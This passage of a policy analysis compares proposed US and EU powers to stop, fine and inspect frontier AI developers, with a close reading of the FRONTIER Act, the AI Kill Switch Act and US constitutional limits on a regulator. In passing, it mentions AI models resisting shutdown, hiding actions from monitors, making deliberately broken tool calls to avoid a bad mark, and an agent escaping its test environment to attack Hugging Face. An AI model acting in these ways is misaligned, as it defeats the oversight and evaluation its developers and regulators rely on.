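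Sanders and Casar would prohibit superintelligence, and ControlAI shares that aim. They argue that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a mistake might be impossible to undo. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told CityNews that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

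Ball answers that technologies have always helped to produce better versions of themselves. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. He calls this weak recursion, and reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. A ban on the weak kind would also stop researchers from using AI to monitor agents, find security flaws and study how models work. This objection to a broad ban is convincing, but supporters of prohibition can accept it and call for a ban on only the strong kind. They would still need a way to bind other countries. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown (Office of Rep. George Whitesides,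 *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Without such tools, a national ban might do little more than change which country builds the system.

The state could also develop AGI itself or take control of the companies that do. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI before China did. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department prepare options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", though the bill takes no position on ownership. A government has no shareholders to satisfy, and it could combine the laboratories' work, guard model weights as it guards weapons designs, and slow down without losing to a domestic competitor. It might still race against other governments, as the commission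 wanted. A president who controlled the most capable AI would also have power that no company has today.

State ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the government would judge the safety of a project whose success it wanted. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict, since it ran the nuclear weapons plants, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress broke the commission up in 1974 and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, but the agencies that ran the weapons plants largely supervised themselves. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned weapons plant near Denver, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

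Supporters of a state project can propose a separate regulator to solve this problem, but its powers would matter more than its formal separation. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to oversee safety at the nuclear weapons plants, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject. A regulator of a state AI laboratory would need security clearance to see all the work and the power to order a stop. It would also need protection from dismissal by whoever runs the project, which would be hard to arrange if that person were the president.

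## Orders to stop a model, and penalties

Congress has never passed a law designed to stop an AI model, so when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export controls. Two House bills would create a dedicated power to stop models, and the European Commission has had one since August. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

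### The emergency order, step by step

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development, deployment and internal use, so it could pause a training run or take a model away from the company's own researchers. It could also be narrow, for example by barring one group of users or allowing a feature only with a particular safeguard. The process would have six steps:

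1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need this official's agreement.
2. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to reply and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards.
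3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days. It describes what must stop, by when, and what would end the order. Congress receives a copy within three days.
4. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
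5. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

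Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requests a hearing the same day. The Secretary must decide by 31 March and then has until 7 April to issue a final order, which would run until 6 July. The developer might therefore wait 37 days before it could ask a judge to look at the evidence. The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

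The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, without requiring that the harm itself be near. A model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in three years carries a risk today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could stop it. A judge might well reject that reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect, but the developer could not get that ruling before a final order. Congress could instead require that the harm be likely within a stated period, such as 90 days.

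Another clause discourages the Secretary from publishing methods for judging such risks. If the Secretary has published methods, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them; otherwise, it does not need an assessment. The bill should require the Secretary to publish the methods.

### Between a bad audit and an emergency

Most problems an audit finds will not be emergencies. The bill gives officials no clear power to order repairs after an audit, so they could wait until the danger became imminent or call an ordinary weakness an emergency. The bill's loose definition of an emergency makes the second option tempting.

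American bank regulators have intermediate steps before they take over a bank. When a bank's capital falls below a set level, it must submit a plan to restore it and limit its growth. If capital falls much further, the regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days. These steps came too late for many banks in the 2008 crisis, because reported capital fell only after the losses had built up. An AI regulator that waited for incidents would also act too late, so it should start its steps when a model fails a test. For example, the Under Secretary could give a developer 30 days to repair a safeguard, then forbid it to take new customers, and then restrict what the model's agents may do.

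In an outline of 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The wait would not depend on an emergency, and officials would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. But it would also delay safe models, and it would help only if somebody tested the models during that time.

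### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to stop a model. Companies would have to build in the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the companies' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

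Lieu argues that officials today have no option between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown "felt around the world", and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Under his bill, an order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Officials could start by slowing the model down or disabling one capability. The FRONTIER Act permits this kind of limit but does not require it.

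The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred, which would be too late to prevent some disasters. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials who learned that a model was about to cause such harm would have to wait until it did, unless the model had already done something else on the list of covered incidents, such as resisting a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. The list is also too broad, because it includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That arguably covers ordinary faults, such as a programming assistant deliberately making a broken tool call to avoid a bad mark.

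The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the attack on Hugging Face and the export controls on Anthropic. The bill probably would not have applied to either. Covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, and the attack began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment. But the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and an unreleased model earns nothing. In Anthropic's case, the known trigger was a jailbreak, which is covered only if the model itself then does something on the bill's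 list of incidents.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise it will lapse then, along with the FRONTIER Act.

### The European power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, already in force for general-purpose models, allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it back from existing ones. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

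| Law or bill | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing in the department; federal court only after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A listed incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
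| AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | For mitigation, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation; otherwise, where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None stated | Hearing beforehand unless the case is urgent; EU General Court within about two months |

The European power to restrict, withdraw or recall models applies to those on the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run or a model that only the developer's staff use. Only the FRONTIER Act expressly covers both cases.

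Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk from the model would have to be near-term, and the FRONTIER Act should copy that condition.

### What a company can switch off

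A model is easiest to stop when it runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June, and officials could check such a shutdown by sending the model a request. A shutdown also stops most agents, wherever they are working, because each step they take depends on an answer from the model. It does not stop programs that an agent has already left on other people's computers.

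The June letter led to a total shutdown because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. An order for a partial shutdown works only if the company has already built a way to carry it out, which the Kill Switch Act would require. Because an untested switch may fail, a regulator should also make companies rehearse shutdowns.

Customers need something to switch to. A company that uses AI to write advertisements can wait a week, but a bank that uses it to detect fraud cannot. The developer can redirect requests to an earlier version of the model, as the Kill Switch Act suggests, if it has kept that version ready and enough chips free to run it. If the older version has the same fault, the bank needs a different supplier or a manual procedure. Developers should give the regulator a list of critical customers in advance, so that officials can leave a hospital connected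 for another day while they cut off everybody else.

Cloud companies may hold copies of a model that they offer to their own customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would bind anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, which should include such a host. Officials should serve the order on the host directly so that it cannot claim it did not know. Under the Kill Switch Act, orders are addressed only to the "covered entity at issue", and a host that earned less than $500 million from the model might not be a covered entity. Whether that host has to stop running the model could then depend on its contract with the developer.

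Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials can order websites to stop offering them and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would reduce casual use, but private copies would remain, so a developer deciding whether to publish should not count a recall as a safeguard.

A training run is easy to pause because developers regularly save the state of the model and can resume from the last saved copy. The main cost is idle equipment. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a pause of 45 days costs up to

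100,000 × $2 × 24 × 45 = $216 million,

and less if the company gives the chips other work. Amodei has said that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, Common Dreams reports. That is almost as long as a provisional order.

It is harder to check that a run has stopped. Officials could look for a fall in the data centre's power use, but there might be none if the company gave the chips other work. They would need logs of which jobs ran on which machines, and someone on site to check the logs against the machines. Internal use is also hard to check, because a few researchers could keep using a copy on hardware that nobody has listed. The Kill Switch Act provides for audits and on-site inspections after an order. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders does not, although its orders would need them more often.

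The FRONTIER Act's rule on derived models is the hardest of all to verify. An order would extend to any later model trained in substantial part on the outputs of the banned one. Text carries no reliable mark of its origin, so a developer could hide the outputs among billions of other documents, and officials would depend on records and whistleblowers. Ordering a company to delete a model's weights would be pointless, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. The Kill Switch Act sensibly requires the company to preserve them, so that investigators can find out what went wrong.

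### When a penalty deters

A fine deters a company that thinks only of money if

size of the penalty × chance of being caught > gain from the violation.

A company with revenue of $60 billion a year earns about $164 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum penalty, for failures such as a late incident report, is $1 million a day, or about 0.6% of the company's daily revenue. Its maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or about 6%. The Kill Switch Act's maximum is $20 million a day, or about 12%. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly turnover comes to $1.8 billion. The company would owe that much under the FRONTIER Act after defying an emergency order for 180 days.

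Suppose a third of the company's revenue comes from one model and half of that remains after costs. The model then earns $27 million a day in profit. Even if it is certain to be caught, the company gains more by ignoring the order and paying the $10 million or $20 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would risk escalating fines for contempt. The daily fine is therefore mainly useful against short delays.

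Secret violations are harder to deter. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and had covered the breach in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have owed at most $26 million for reporting 26 days late. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty falls to $5.2 million, which may be less than the business the company would lose by reporting. Doubling the chance of discovery deters as much as doubling the fine, without ruining a company that made an honest mistake. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily when they set a fine. This encourages disclosure because a company would pay less if it reported a violation than if it were caught.

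The way officials count violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. The FRONTIER Act treats each day as a separate violation but does not specify whether serving 1,000 customers on one day in breach of an order is one violation or 1,000. The maximum penalty for that day could therefore be $10 million or $10 billion. A company cannot plan for a range that wide, and prosecutors could use it to force a settlement. Congress should define the unit, perhaps as one model on one day, and raise the maximum per violation if the resulting penalty is too low.

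Flat fines also burden small companies more than large ones. A start-up with revenue of $100 million a year earns about $274,000 a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be more than three times its daily revenue, but would barely affect the largest companies. A percentage of turnover treats them more equally. It needs a minimum for companies that have investors but no sales, and the EU's is €15 million.

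A prison sentence punishes an executive personally, while shareholders pay a company's fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty. The sworn quarterly certificates in Jayapal's charter plan would make managers ask questions, but prosecutors would still have to prove what a manager knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the similar American rule for company accounts, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. An order addressed to a named executive would be easier to enforce, because that person could not claim ignorance of it.

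Where developers need a licence, the regulator can revoke it, which would cost a large company far more than any of these fines. But revoking it would also hurt customers, so officials might never dare to do it. A six-month ban on new releases is a more credible threat because customers keep their existing services while the company falls behind its competitors.

### Orders that are wrong and orders that come too late

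If a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year, a mistaken 45-day shutdown costs about $6.2 billion. When the possible loss is $1 trillion, the shutdown is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. An official could honestly believe that on thin evidence, or easily claim it dishonestly. If the possible damage is just over $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's minimum, and no lives are at risk, the same shutdown would cost more than it saved even if the catastrophe were certain. Congress should therefore add the Kill Switch Act's proportionality requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

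A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to punish a company for supporting the other party could wait until a week before a major launch, claim that there was no time for notice, and issue a provisional order. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would conduct it. If the Secretary let the order lapse after five or six weeks, the evidence might never reach a court, because judges could review a provisional order only after a final one. Claims that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional are exempt from this limit, but a complaint of political revenge might not qualify. The public might not learn of the order from the government either, since the Secretary is required to publish only final orders, renewals and withdrawals.

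Some of the bill's safeguards would help. Congress would see the order within three days, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The section would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to prevent improvised measures like the June letter, but an official could get around it by giving another reason, such as espionage. It could also conflict with the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills unchanged. That act does not refer to the FRONTIER Act, so a company could argue that an order from Homeland Security was unenforceable.

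A company could challenge a Kill Switch Act order in the appeals court immediately, which is better protection than the FRONTIER Act offers in the first weeks. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require it to be lifted once the danger has passed. If the Secretary did not answer the company's petition within five days, the petition would count as denied.

Anthropic's draft protects best against political abuse, because a judge would see the evidence before the model was stopped. This could be quick, since federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. But a judge may hesitate over technical evidence that took specialists weeks to understand, and an agent that is breaking into power companies can do great damage in an afternoon. A reasonable compromise is to let the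 Secretary stop a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge could consult a technical expert chosen by neither side.

A Secretary could also abuse the power by not using it against a favoured company. If a verifier reported that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act would oblige the Secretary only to consider an order. The bill sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the reports to Congress to list refusals. The verifier may also take up to 72 hours to refer the case, which is too long for a cyberattack in progress. It should have to telephone the department immediately and send the written referral afterwards. The Secretary should then have 24 hours to issue an order or give Congress written reasons for refusing.

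## Legal limits on the regulator

A company that receives a shutdown order, a fine or an inspector's demand can challenge its legality in court. In the United States, such challenges have become easier to win. Accounting Today groups the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission with other decisions that restrict regulation under unclear statutes and trials before agencies' own judges. Congress can still create a strong AI regulator, but it needs to word each power separately because a different legal doctrine limits each one.

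### Making rules

An agency can make binding rules only under a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of great economic and political weight, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a vague phrase in an old air-pollution law to push electricity generation away from coal. The Federal Trade Commission's general power over "unfair or deceptive" practices would therefore almost certainly not support a licensing system for frontier models. Congress can satisfy the doctrine by stating the power explicitly, for example by writing that the regulator may refuse permission to release a frontier model.

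Judges also decide for themselves what a statute means. For 40 years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. If the Under Secretary for AI Security ruled that new weights are a "substantial modification" under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could disagree. Congress can prevent this by expressly letting the official define the term. The judge would then check only that the official stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned sensibly.

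Drafting errors are also more dangerous without that deference. The July text of the U.S. House bill cites "subsection (l)" of its definitions for the compute threshold, but the definitions are numbered and have no subsection (l). Courts usually correct obvious errors like this, but a company facing a fine of $1 million a day would have good reason to contest them.

Congress may not hand over its own power to legislate, so it must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The statute puts no numerical cap on the charges that the Federal Communications Commission sets for the fund, but it limits the Commission to raising what is "sufficient" for listed purposes. The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test, because it defines catastrophic risk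 in deaths and dollars and requires officials to weigh that risk against a model's benefits. An instruction to "make AI safe" would be much easier to challenge.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Before issuing them, the Under Secretary would have to publish drafts, invite comments and answer the important ones. A court could overturn a rule if the Under Secretary had ignored a serious objection to it. Congress could reduce the risk of hurried mistakes by allowing interim rules for a year.

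### Inspecting

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises. An inspector normally needs consent or a warrant, but an inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the inspector need only show that the company is due for inspection under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every large developer once a year.

Some industries get less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because dismantling cars was a closely regulated business. Such inspections must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit their time, place and scope.

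Congress should not rely on declaring frontier AI a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels, which cities have licensed for generations. It struck down a law that let police arrest hotel owners who refused to show their guest registers on the spot. A company outside the four industries must be able to take an inspector's demand to a neutral decision-maker before it can be penalised for refusing. A statute could meet this rule by giving a developer two working days to challenge a demand before a judge. It should also include the limits from *Burger*, in case a court later accepts that AI is closely regulated.

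The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead of inspectors, and a very large developer that refused them access would owe up to $1 million a day. The Fourth Amendment may still apply to private verifiers. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them, although it found the tests reasonable. Under the bill, the Attorney General must sue to collect the fine, but the fine could grow every day before a judge heard the developer's objection. Congress should add the same two-day procedure to this bill.

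### Requiring disclosure and barring release

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, but *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) lets the government require factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's own services if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and does not burden the company too much. The date of a test, its score and the compute used for training fit this description fairly well.

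A legal duty to give opinions about risk is less secure. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two state laws because they compelled companies to give opinions. One made social media companies explain how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The other made online businesses assess how their products might harm children, and the court objected even though those assessments went only to state officials. An AI developer could argue that a requirement to describe its model's catastrophic risks also demands an opinion on a disputed subject. The government could answer that listed companies have long had to describe their risks to investors. Congress could make the duty safer by asking for test results and safeguards first, and by stating that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one question.

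A ban on release raises the old dispute over whether computer code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

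This reasoning is hard to apply to model weights. People can read source code but not a trillion parameters, which suggests that weights are more like a machine part. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's answers partly reflect its developer's choices about what it should say. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are protected speech. The government's case is strongest when it restricts a paid service because the model can break into computers, and weakest when it forbids a university to publish weights for research.

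If releasing a model counts as speech, the burden of proof becomes a serious problem for licensing. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unlawful, whereas a true licence requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a permit system that disregards the content of speech avoids this burden and needs only clear standards and access to a court. An American licence should therefore depend on what a model can do, and the statute should forbid officials to consider the opinions it expresses. Courts would strike down a test like China's, which mostly checks answers for forbidden content.

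### Fining

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. The decision covers penalties that are meant to punish and that resemble those courts have traditionally imposed. It leaves an exception for certain "public rights", such as claims to government benefits, but the boundary of that exception is unclear.

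The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because the Attorney General, or a participating state attorney general, would sue for the penalty in court. A jury would decide whether the company broke the law, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge could then set the amount. But a trial may come a year or more after the violation. An injunction needs no jury, so Congress should let the regulator seek one immediately and leave the fine for later.

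### Using private examiners

Private bodies may help to regulate if an official with real authority supervises them. Congress once let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Four years later the Court accepted a revised system in which the industry's boards proposed prices and a government commission decided. It confirmed the rule in *Consumers' Research*, upholding a private company's role in calculating the telephone fund's needs because the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission.

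The current dispute concerns the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most American brokers must join and that the SEC supervises. FINRA tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it, because Alpine would otherwise have gone out of business before the SEC could correct a mistake. The court let FINRA continue its case against the firm.

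The FRONTIER Act probably provides enough supervision, because only officials could issue orders. If Congress let a verifier block a release, the Under Secretary would have to confirm the decision before it took effect, because a three-month delay might do the developer damage that no later review could undo. The same applies to any body the industry might set up to police itself.

### Protecting the head from dismissal

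For 90 years Congress shielded the heads of many agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any such reason. According to ABA Journal, he was also replacing other perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could dismiss Slaughter without such a reason. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

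The majority did not fully define executive power, but it counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as part of it. An AI regulator would do at least two of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of such a commission from being removed without cause.

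The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, one of its governors, stay in office while her case continues, by five votes to four according to Texas Standard. The Congressional Research Service attributes the result to the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". An AI regulator could not claim a comparable one. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower point that the administration had not let Cook answer the charges against her.

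It is less certain whether Congress can protect lower officials from dismissal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could presumably dismiss them. The Supreme Court has twice let Congress protect officials whom a department head appoints, but *Slaughter* puts those decisions in doubt. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court held that a department head could appoint the members of a health panel partly because he could also remove them at will. If Congress took away the Secretary's power to remove the Under Secretary at will, the president might have to make the appointment, with Senate confirmation.

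Congress can still control how the regulator makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, procedural rules, a minimum number of members for any decision, and votes that require more than a simple majority. But if a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act, the president could dismiss the two and leave their seats empty. The commission could then neither approve nor stop a model. A four-vote rule is therefore better reserved for decisions that weaken protection, such as raising the compute threshold. For ordinary decisions, Congress could instead require published reasons and review by a court, whose judges the president cannot dismiss.

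### Federal law against state law

Preemption is the rule by which federal law overrides state law. Congress can specify which state rules a federal law overrides. Even if it does not, federal law overrides a state rule when a company cannot obey both or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do.

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the preemption covers the same subjects the bill regulates. But the bill does not define "new", which could mean imposed after the federal law or additional to its requirements. Trahan's revision, outlined in November, would instead use "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force.

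| State rule | July text, if "new" means later | July text, if "new" means additional | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law and Illinois's audit law, both already enacted | Survive | Fall where they go beyond the federal duties | Survive where more protective |
| A similar law that a state passes after the federal one | Falls | Falls where it goes beyond the federal duties | Survives where more protective |
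| An audit requirement for companies that sell AI to the state | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |

The July clause also covers far more companies than the rest of the bill. It applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10²⁶ training operations. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties to the federal regulator, yet no state could impose a new requirement that it report the theft of its weights. Congress could close this gap by overriding state rules only for the developers and duties that the federal law covers.

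Supporters of federal preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state laws burden small companies most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the group's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging what a few duties on frontier developers would cost.

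Opponents fear that federal law will stop states from responding to new dangers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that an earlier House draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling", Roll Call (2026) reported. That draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, calls three years "a lifetime in AI". The July clause is narrower than the draft but has no expiry date.

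The floor version resolves most of this objection, but somebody then has to decide which law is more protective. A state might make developers publish incident reports that federal law keeps confidential. The public would learn of the danger sooner, but so would attackers. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rule. Judges have more experience with that rule than with ranking laws by how protective they are. The bill may lose its Republican support if it includes the floor.

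The administration has tried to displace state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports Butler's objection that neither the president nor the commission has this power. He is largely right. An agency can displace state law with a binding rule that Congress authorised it to make, but a policy statement is not binding, and the task force has to persuade a court. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled.

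### The European limits

EU law starts with a stricter rule on delegating power to agencies. In 1958 an Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged charges set by two private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the European authorities. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion. In 2014 it relaxed this rule somewhat and let the EU's securities agency ban certain trades, because the law set precise conditions for a ban.

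The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, so the *Meroni* rule hardly restricts it. The rule would matter if the EU moved the work to a separate agency. That agency could run tests and apply numerical limits, but the Commission would probably still have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

A provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides against it, normally with at least ten working days to reply. Professional secrecy binds officials even after they leave. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court held that the Commission can demand documents and facts but cannot make a company admit a violation. By the same reasoning, it could ask an AI provider which safeguards were active on 3 May, but not why the provider broke the law that day. American companies have no constitutional privilege against handing over incriminating records.

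The EU principle of proportionality, which has no general equivalent in American law, requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, to go no further than necessary and to impose no burden out of proportion to its benefit. If disabling one tool would remove the danger, the Commission may not withdraw the whole model. Judges usually give the Commission considerable room in technical matters, so a challenge on this ground is most likely to succeed against a plainly excessive order.

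The Commission imposes fines itself, without a jury, but the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or even increase them.

### A developer refuses an inspector

Suppose Congress has given federal inspectors the power to examine models that the FRONTIER Act does not cover. An inspector asks to test an unreleased model that 300 employees use for research, and the developer refuses.

The inspector serves a written demand rather than forcing her way in. In it she names the model and the tests, and explains that she is requiring them because the company's last quarterly summary did not mention this model. She also orders the company to preserve the weights and logs, since the company could otherwise retrain the model during the legal dispute. On Wednesday the company takes four objections to a federal judge.

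The developer's lawyers first argue that the law does not cover unreleased models. If the statute borrowed the FRONTIER Act's definition, which covers models "made available or used" in commerce, the judge would probably count 300 researchers working with the model as use. The developer would have a much better argument if the model had just finished training and nobody had used it yet. The statute should therefore cover a model from the start of its training.

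The developer also calls the demand an unreasonable search. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may require information if the request is within its authority, definite enough and relevant. The request for the tests meets that standard, but the judge strikes out the inspector's request for every employee's messages from the past three years.

The most serious objection to an inspection is that it could expose trade secrets. These count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them secret and then discloses them. This risk does not justify refusing the inspection. To protect the secrets, the judge orders the inspector to work on the company's machines and take no model weights away.

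Finally, the developer claims that the demand violates its freedom of speech. The judge quickly rejects this claim because the inspector has not asked the company to say anything or to withhold anything from the public.

The judge rules the following Monday, and the inspector starts work on Tuesday. If the company still refuses, it is in contempt of court and the judge can impose rising daily fines without a jury. The Attorney General can separately seek a penalty for the refusal, which a jury would consider months later. The statute should not penalize the company for the week in which the judge was considering a reasonable objection, or the right to object would offer little protection.

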